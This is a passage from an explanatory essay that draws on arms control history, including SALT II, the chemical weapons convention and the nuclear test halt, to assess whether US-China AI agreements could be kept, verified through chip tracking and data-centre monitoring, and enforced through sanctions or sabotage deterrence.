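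The treaty allowed both arsenals to grow. When Ronald Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would stop observing it, he complained that it "codified major arms buildups rather than reductions". His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), compared the limits on multiple-warhead missiles with what each side had in 1979.

| Launchers for missiles with several warheads | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 | SALT II limit for each side |
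|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 550 | about 600 | 820 |
| Land-based and submarine missiles together | about 1,050 | about 750 | 1,200 |

SALT II limited launchers but did not directly cap the total number of warheads. Soviet ballistic missile warheads rose from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 while the United States and the Soviet Union were observing the treaty. Downs and colleagues estimated that it allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

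The most demanding part of SALT II was an overall ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 270, while the United States was already below the limit. Moscow does not seem to have made this cut. According to a 1986 Pentagon assessment, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet Military Power*, it still had more than 2,500. The treaty was not in force, so Moscow had no legal duty to make the reduction, but its otherwise good record on SALT II does not extend to this ceiling.

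In the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Strategic Forces in the 1990s in a No-SALT Environment* (1986), US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 12,000 long-range warheads by 1990 within the limits, and between 12,000 and 14,000 without them. They saw "little appreciable difference" between the two. By 1996 the gap could widen, to 14,000 or 15,000 warheads within the limits and between 16,000 and 20,000 if Moscow deliberately expanded its forces without them. But the agencies thought the smaller force would already exceed reasonable military needs, and that a much larger one would hurt Soviet plans to modernise industry. The limits therefore required little of Moscow in the short run, though they might have required more later.

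The limits required the United States to retire old weapons when it added new ones. In 1985 Reagan ordered the dismantling of a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay within them. The next year a new submarine was about to begin sea trials, and two more old ones had to be retired. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting* record how Reagan's advisers weighed the choice.

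John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, argued that two old submarines were not worth keeping and that another 100 warheads would add little to the existing 7,000. He said that breaking the arms limits would distress allies, cause trouble in Congress and give Moscow an excuse to ignore the limits too. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to declare that the United States would stop complying. Reagan doubted that submarines on their "last legs" were worth keeping, and he later retired the two, as the navy had long planned.

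Congress and the risk of a Soviet response gave him further reasons to stay within the limits. The Senate had voted 82 to 17 in 1984 to urge continued restraint, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The newspaper also judged that Moscow could take advantage of an end to the limits more quickly than Washington, because it could deploy new ten-warhead missiles without scrapping older ones.

The United States broke the SALT II limits when they got in the way of a programme it wanted. It was fitting B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, and the 131st would take it over one of the limits unless it retired something else. In November 1986, Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the president's advisers unanimously favoured deploying the bomber without retiring anything. The bomber landed at its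 base in Texas that month, ending seven years of US observance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

Reagan blamed Soviet violations, including a banned new missile and the encryption of data from missile tests. Chayes and Chayes considered nearly all such American charges open to dispute, except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Reagan's own officials disagreed about the numbers. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, told the White House meeting that Moscow had exceeded the launcher limit for five years, while Whitehead said it had respected the numerical limits. It is therefore hard to tell whether the alleged cheating or the growing burden of the limits contributed more to the decision. After his announcement, Reagan still promised not to deploy more missile launchers and bombers than the Soviet Union, as long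 as the threat did not change significantly.

SALT II fits the enforcement school's account fairly well. Its limits required little change from either side, and each could respond to a breach by building up its own forces. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads Downs and colleagues' work as showing that fear of such a response helped the superpowers keep some of their agreements, even though the texts provided for no punishment. The fact that SALT II was never ratified mattered much less. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient times onward and found that legal status made little or no difference to whether they succeeded, while fear that an enemy would respond in kind often helped.

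### Destroying the US chemical weapons stockpile

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks under international inspection. The United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents. On 7 July 2023, workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed the last of the declared stockpile, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

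This was more than a decade late. The original deadline was 2007, and the United States also missed an extended deadline of April 2012, by which time it had destroyed about 90 percent of the stockpile. People living near the storage sites in Kentucky and Colorado had objected to burning the weapons, so the army had to develop other methods. It also needed environmental permits. The convention's other members imposed no sanctions. They told the states that were running late to finish as soon as possible and asked for regular reports and visits, much as Chayes and Chayes would have advised.

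The work cost tens of billions of dollars, but the convention largely required the United States to finish something it had already decided to do. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the old stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the convention took effect, and some of the rockets were leaking. Washington and Moscow had also signed an agreement in 1990 on destroying chemical weapons.

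The Chemical Weapons Convention required some real concessions. The United States gave up newer "binary" weapons, in which two less dangerous chemicals mix to form a nerve agent after firing, and it accepted foreign inspectors at its military sites. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush also promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the convention took effect.

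Chemical weapons still had some military value. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks and protective clothing, which slows them down and makes their fire less accurate. But most governments have decided that this advantage does not justify the suffering or the risk that the enemy will use gas too. The United States could give up chemical weapons more easily than most states because it had powerful conventional forces and a nuclear arsenal.

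Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet the states that have them have kept them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to military value, which they consider the most important influence on whether governments want to limit a weapon, though they add that it is too simple to say governments ban only useless weapons. The destruction of the US chemical stockpile shows that the United States can carry out a costly promise over several decades and many changes of government. It is weak evidence that the United States would give up a weapon it considered decisive.

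### The halt to nuclear explosive tests

The halt to nuclear testing required more of some countries than of others. The Soviet Union's last acknowledged nuclear explosion was in October 1990, the United States' in September 1992 and China's in July 1996. Russia has not announced any since it inherited the Soviet arsenal. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already stopped testing above ground under a 1963 treaty, as the historian David Kaiser wrote in Time.

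The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States, China and Russia signed it, but it has never entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. As with SALT II, the governments were observing a limit that was not fully binding on them.

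Each country gave up the most direct way to learn whether a new warhead design works when it stopped explosive nuclear testing. The United States lost the least, having already carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and about 45 by China. It replaced testing with computer simulations, powerful lasers and subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The directors of its weapons laboratories have since assessed the arsenal every year without asking for an explosive test.

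The test ban constrained China more because China had less test data. But China chose when to accept the ban. It kept testing for several years after Moscow and Washington had stopped, and signed only after it had completed its planned series of nuclear tests. Its arsenal has since grown quickly, which makes new test data more valuable to it.

The halt in nuclear testing has lasted partly because no country could expect to resume alone. If the United States resumed, China and Russia would probably follow. China, which has run the fewest tests of the three, would have the most to learn, and the United States would lose some of the advantage it has from its old test data. A worldwide network of sensors also makes large explosions hard to hide.

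The main dispute is over very small explosions. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT and had muffled explosions to hide them from seismic sensors. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The organisation that runs the sensor network said its evidence for that day was not enough to establish a nuclear test.

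US officials have sent mixed signals about whether the country will resume explosive nuclear tests. In October 2025, Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. After the accusation against China, a State Department official said the United States did intend to test on an equal basis, but that this did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere.

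If the accusation is true, China broke the limit only where others could not easily check. If it is false, the United States may be preparing to abandon a limit that China has kept. Either way, all three countries have gone without large tests for about thirty years. For the United States, that mostly meant keeping a limit that protected its own lead.

### What to expect from AI rules

On this evidence, Washington and Beijing would probably follow AI rules that require little of them, even without a ratified treaty or a court to enforce it. A promise that no AI system will launch nuclear weapons on its own could last for decades if neither military wants to give AI that decision. But keeping that promise would be little evidence of whether either country would accept Scher and colleagues' cap on training, which would forbid models that American and Chinese companies are already building.

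Scharre and Lamberth expect narrow rules to have the best chance. They think a ban on all military AI would be about as practical as a late-nineteenth-century promise not to use industry in war. Governments may find it easier to give up a new weapon before their armed forces rely on it, but they may also refuse because they do not yet know how useful it will be.

A rule can also become more demanding after governments have accepted it. The SALT II ceiling that the United States broke in 1986 had barely constrained it until it had too many new bombers. The same could happen much faster with AI. If two governments capped computing power slightly above the level used for today's largest models, they would give up almost nothing at first, but within a year or two developers might want to train models well above the cap. The first good evidence about compliance would come when a government had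 to cancel a valuable model that its military or companies had already planned and paid for.

A change in beliefs could have the opposite effect. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that new ideas and technologies had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If both governments came to think that training such a model was more dangerous than falling behind, they would hold back even without a treaty, and a strict cap would ask little of them. Until then, each would have a reason to cheat on a strict cap, and a stronger one if it expected the other side not to notice.

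## Whether a breach would be detected

A government that had promised to limit its AI could prove that it was keeping its word by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere. Governments almost never agree to this, because inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. This is the transparency–security trade-off, which *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes as the main obstacle to arms control.

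### How good detection has to be

In Coe and Vaynman's model, State B could arm in secret, and State A offers B a better settlement of their disputes if B does not arm. In each short period, B decides whether to work on the banned weapon. If A catches B doing so, the deal ends and both states return to what they would have had without it, such as an arms race.

Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A must rely on national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals. A deal can then hold if

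δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

- δ is the discount factor, as in the tariff example.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A notices a period of secret work that has not yet succeeded.
- k is what the work costs B.
- S is the surplus, meaning everything the two states together save by keeping the deal. It is the most that A can offer B for complying.
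- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and V is what B gets after the deal collapses. W − V is therefore the prize for cheating.

The left side is what B stands to lose. B's reward ends if the weapon works, because everyone then finds out, or if the work fails and A notices. The right side is the expected prize minus the cost of the work.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1 and S is 1. These values are invented. The left side of the condition is then 0.19 + 0.76τ. If the prize is 2, the right side is 0.28, and A needs a 12 percent chance of detecting the work in each period. If the prize is 4, A needs about a 62 percent chance. If the prize is 6, A would need more than 100 percent, so no deal is possible.

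The last result holds only because S stayed at 1 while the prize grew, but the two are linked in the full model. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only cheating, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always be enough for a deal, however decisive the weapon. If A were certain to spot cheating at once, a breach would only put both states where they would have been without a deal, so they may as well try a deal and save the cost of arming.

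Inspections usually expose other things too, which limits how many B can accept. Suppose the prize is 4 and A's satellites give it a 30 percent chance of detecting a breach. Inspections would have to raise that chance to 62 percent. A deal is possible if A would learn enough to prefer attacking B only once the chance passed 80 percent, but not if A would reach that point at 50 percent.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

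After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had hidden the progress of its nuclear programme before the war and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

If Beijing or Washington refused to admit inspectors, that would be weak evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, nearly always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety. Thorough inspections would have had to cover his palaces and the Special Security Office, which guarded his life as well as concealing the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate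 with coup plotters. Washington took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that investigators searched the country thoroughly after the invasion, at modest cost. But by then the regime that such a search would have endangered had fallen.

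Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. These treaties had no inspections because espionage was enough. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign spies and newspapers would report it long before it could fight. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss a rival's small breach of the tonnage limits, but it expected to detect any large one.

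Armies and air forces were harder to watch. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspections would have helped, as the Allies had found when they supervised German disarmament after the First World War. But Britain did not want inspectors to reveal that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, because France might then have lost faith in Britain's guarantee of its security against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed on limits for land or air forces.

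During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in the SALT I agreements of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute it to missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so US intelligence struggled to tell the two programmes apart. By the early 1970s, most of the missiles were in silos, while space rockets still stood on large, well-known launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments can make a limit easier to check by keeping military and civilian equipment visibly separate.

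The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and Washington eventually decided that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants either. The two sides settled for narrower inspections. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. A sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

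Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, rather than to protect Soviet power. The trade-off therefore depends partly on what leaders believe inspectors would find and whose advice they take.

Leaders also decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than seismological findings. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

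### How often treaties provide for checking

Most arms control treaties do not let an independent body check compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. Some gave an independent body access, others relied on governments to report on themselves, and others only let members raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The group did the analysis at a two-day Uppsala University event for specialists and students in April 2026, using the university's arms control data.

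States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They made two in the 2010s, and one of those, the New START treaty on US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

States can sometimes check an agreement that has no formal oversight. The warship treaties had no inspection clauses, but their members could check them well enough. The collapse in new verified agreements is more worrying for AI, because the limits that matter most would probably need inspections. Wan and colleagues think that states accept verification when they trust each other and both feel highly vulnerable, and that these conditions have passed. Vaynman is more hopeful in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). She argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make a deal possible, and that states which had expected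 their rival to deceive them then choose intensive verification.

Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected country cannot refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, another of the Uppsala groups, report that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, though they give no figures. A country that suspected China or the United States would have to accuse the great power itself, rather than a state it protects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

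### What outsiders can see of AI

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. But if some went missing on the way, border guards would struggle to find them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for detectors to pick up.

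Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company. In a separate project that looked only at large sites, it located the data centres that house about 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others but might be unable to account for around a million.

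Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard measure, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

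Whether this is good enough depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10^27. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, a secret site would reach the two limits in roughly these times:

| Secret site | Would satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
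|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Probably not | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually, unless the owner hid it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very likely, though hiding it is possible | 7 hours | 10 months |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break the stricter limit in a month. A government would need about 80,000 chips to break the looser limit within a year, and those would be hard to hide. The looser limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it allows much more powerful AI. As researchers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, governments would have to lower the limit to prevent the same dangers, and breaches would become harder to detect.

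The rule that Scher and colleagues propose for groups of more than 16 chips would depend on sales records, chip tracking and informers, because satellites could not find a group that small.

Research on better algorithms leaves even fewer visible signs. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would still need bigger, more visible tests to find out which to use. At present it would also need rare experts, who might reveal it. That risk of exposure will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, partly because a project that no longer needed human experts would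 need only computing power.

Military use of an ordinary model may be the hardest breach to detect from outside. The same model can plan deliveries or select targets, and inspectors couldn't tell which from the building or the chips. This makes the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen very difficult to verify. Inspectors would need to watch command systems at work to confirm that people take part in major military decisions, and neither military is likely to allow that. Even with that access, inspectors would have trouble distinguishing an officer who thought about each recommendation from one who approved every recommendation within seconds.

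### Methods for checking, and what exists now

To verify a limit on large-scale AI, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are being used as their owners say, and that there are no undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to do this, and focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

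| Method | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips might need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices check whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but needs more research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Could be added to existing chips, but needs more research |
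| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Usable now, but depends on how loyal the staff are to the project |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, but people may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Several of the technical methods work like an audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one in which inspectors capture all the data going in and out of a data centre. They record the time and a "hash" of the data, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. Later they can ask the owner to show that the declared work matches the recorded codes. If it does, they can be satisfied that the data centre was not also doing secret work. The method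 cannot reveal a second data centre that the owner never declared.

These tools are still at an early stage. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools and so has an interest in promoting them, is testing network taps on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing is running trials in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. A large data centre has hundreds or thousands of racks, and its owner might be a government with far greater resources than any test team.

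Washington and Beijing's planned channel for reporting AI incidents would presumably rely on each government to report its own failures. Bessent did not explain how the channel would work when he proposed it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

### The claim that AI cannot be verified

Serious scholarship supports David Sacks's remark that "we can't verify." Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found that two features make arms control difficult: inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, and the technology is so widespread that inspecting it would expose many other secrets. Nuclear technology has only the first feature. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

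Satellites came to have both problems. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. Washington said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a way to prove it, and would not let Soviet inspectors examine American space systems. The talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect military AI to be in it too, because its purpose is hidden in computer code and armed forces will use it for almost everything. They suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of what they build, although violations would then become visible only after the damage was done.

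This argument is strong against a ban on particular military uses. It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option that the interwar powers never took, a ban on all mechanised vehicles. No one would have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory, but countries would have had to give up tractors. A cap on training would likewise forbid useful civilian models along with dangerous ones, which makes it easier to verify but harder to accept.

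Detection also doesn't have to be perfect. If three independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 66 percent chance, which would be enough in the invented example with a prize of 4. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident of detecting violations if research on the technical methods makes significant progress. But the methods may be less independent than they look, because a government that can keep its engineers silent can probably also disguise the building and falsify the purchase records.

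The harder objection is that monitoring could expose secrets. A large data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once. According to Daley, inspectors checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. He wants equipment that reveals only whether the owner has complied and lets the owner confirm that nothing else leaked. Researchers have tested ways to reduce such leaks on a few limited tasks, but no one has shown that these methods would work against a rival state. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Governments could therefore become less willing to accept monitoring as it improves.

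The trade-off may be more severe for one country than the other. Coe and Vaynman found that during the Cold War, the United States thought its open society put it at a disadvantage because the Soviet Union could learn a lot about it without inspections. The United States therefore pushed for inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted. The United States could face the same imbalance with China today. Researchers from both countries have begun to study the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could allow more cooperation on cross-border risks.

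Modest agreements would need less verification. Daley thinks the two governments might agree to declare large training runs in advance, without limiting them, if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. Critics could still reject such a deal by treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that no one could verify it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI treaties are especially vulnerable to secret defection, because verification is difficult and a side that defects loses little. How much it loses depends partly on how soon the other side finds out and what it can do then. As Daley points out, if inspectors discover a banned training run only after someone has finished and copied the model, their government learns of the breach too late to prevent it.

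## What can be done to a major power that is caught, and how quickly

A government that discovers a breach has to make the violator regret it, and has to act before the violator can use what it has built. The strongest responses against a small country include UN sanctions and air strikes, but China and the United States can veto UN sanctions and threaten nuclear war over air strikes.

### From exposure to force

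The mildest response is to publish the evidence. Any government with good intelligence can do this, though doing so may reveal how it got the evidence. Publicity alone has done little against great powers. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar only under further pressure, and China denied the accusation that it had conducted secret nuclear tests. Exposure is more useful for persuading allies to join in stronger measures.

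The injured state can also resume its own development. Only a country near the AI frontier can do this, but it needs nobody's permission. Doing so restarts the race that the agreement had stopped, which is worst for the government that fears AI most. The United States did this when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. It could again build the missiles the treaty had banned, but Russia did not return to compliance and announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits, as Scher and colleagues note.

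Any country that trades with the violator can impose sanctions, but they work poorly unless its other suppliers join in. In 1980, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Soviets bought grain elsewhere, American farmers lost business, and Reagan lifted the embargo the next year. Soviet troops stayed until 1989. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Russia was still fighting three years later. Both cases suggest that a great power can absorb heavy economic losses for something it considers vital, although neither involved a broken arms treaty, and a government may give up a secret project more readily than a war.

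Chip controls could do more, because they withhold the chips a violator needs to continue the breach. The United States can use them because its companies and allies dominate the supply of advanced chips. But the controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need, as it did in 2025. China has stayed close behind in AI despite the existing controls, which also leave Washington with less to threaten, since it can hardly punish a future breach with restrictions it already imposes. It would have more leverage if it eased some of them as part of an agreement and could restore them after a violation.

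States with skilled hackers or spies inside a rival's project can sabotage it, but doing so invites retaliation and exposes their methods once the victim finds the damage. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. There is no well-documented case of sabotage stopping a great power's main weapons programme.

Force is also untested as a way to make a nuclear-armed major power comply. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025), but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. An attack would be far more dangerous now that China has hundreds of warheads.

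### The Security Council veto

The UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions and can authorise military action. It sanctioned North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, even though North Korea had already withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A UN Security Council decision to impose sanctions or authorize force needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, including China and the United States, can block it by voting against. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but this rule does not cover sanctions or force, so either country could veto such measures against itself. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

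No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions. Removing the veto in the Security Council would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

### Enforcement in a draft AI treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, has a faster procedure but a similar veto. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the agreement. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

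If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action. But it can approve inspections and act on violations only by consensus, and the voting rule doesn't exclude the accused country, so Washington or Beijing could block a finding against itself.

The draft therefore lets a member act alone. If there is credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the rules, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must end when the threat does. The member must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

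The other members, including the target, promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. This is the least believable promise in the draft, because a government that sincerely denied cheating would have to let a rival bomb its data centres without responding. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the attacker too could block a finding against itself. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI model is one.

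A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to disable or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it later worked on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond any precedent they could readily find. They cite Iraq, Iran and North Korea as precedents for enforcement. None of these is a great power, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions.

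Another proposal is to put the means of enforcement in place beforehand. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's AI chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Either method would be much faster than sanctions. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use the switch during an unrelated crisis.

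### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect rivals to threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They reason that if only one state had superintelligence, it could dominate every other state or lose control of the technology. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance could therefore expect rivals to sabotage its project before either happened. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and perhaps wider hostilities.

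They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π,

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when π is 90 percent, and 910 when π is 10 percent. The paper argues that the loser of an AI race would have no way to retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Threats would have to work before anyone won.

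Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and say critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that it does not require the victim to know who attacked, since a government can fear sabotage without knowing where it will come from.

But a government does need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a huge number of AI systems developing their successors without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that this red line comes very late, when a rival might have little time to notice and respond.

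Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a government would notice at once if its power grid failed but might not notice that a foreign company had automated its research.

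Sabotage may also only delay a project. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected just 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If someone corrupts an AI model during training, its developers can return to an earlier saved copy. In the war games the essay's author had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well risk continuing.

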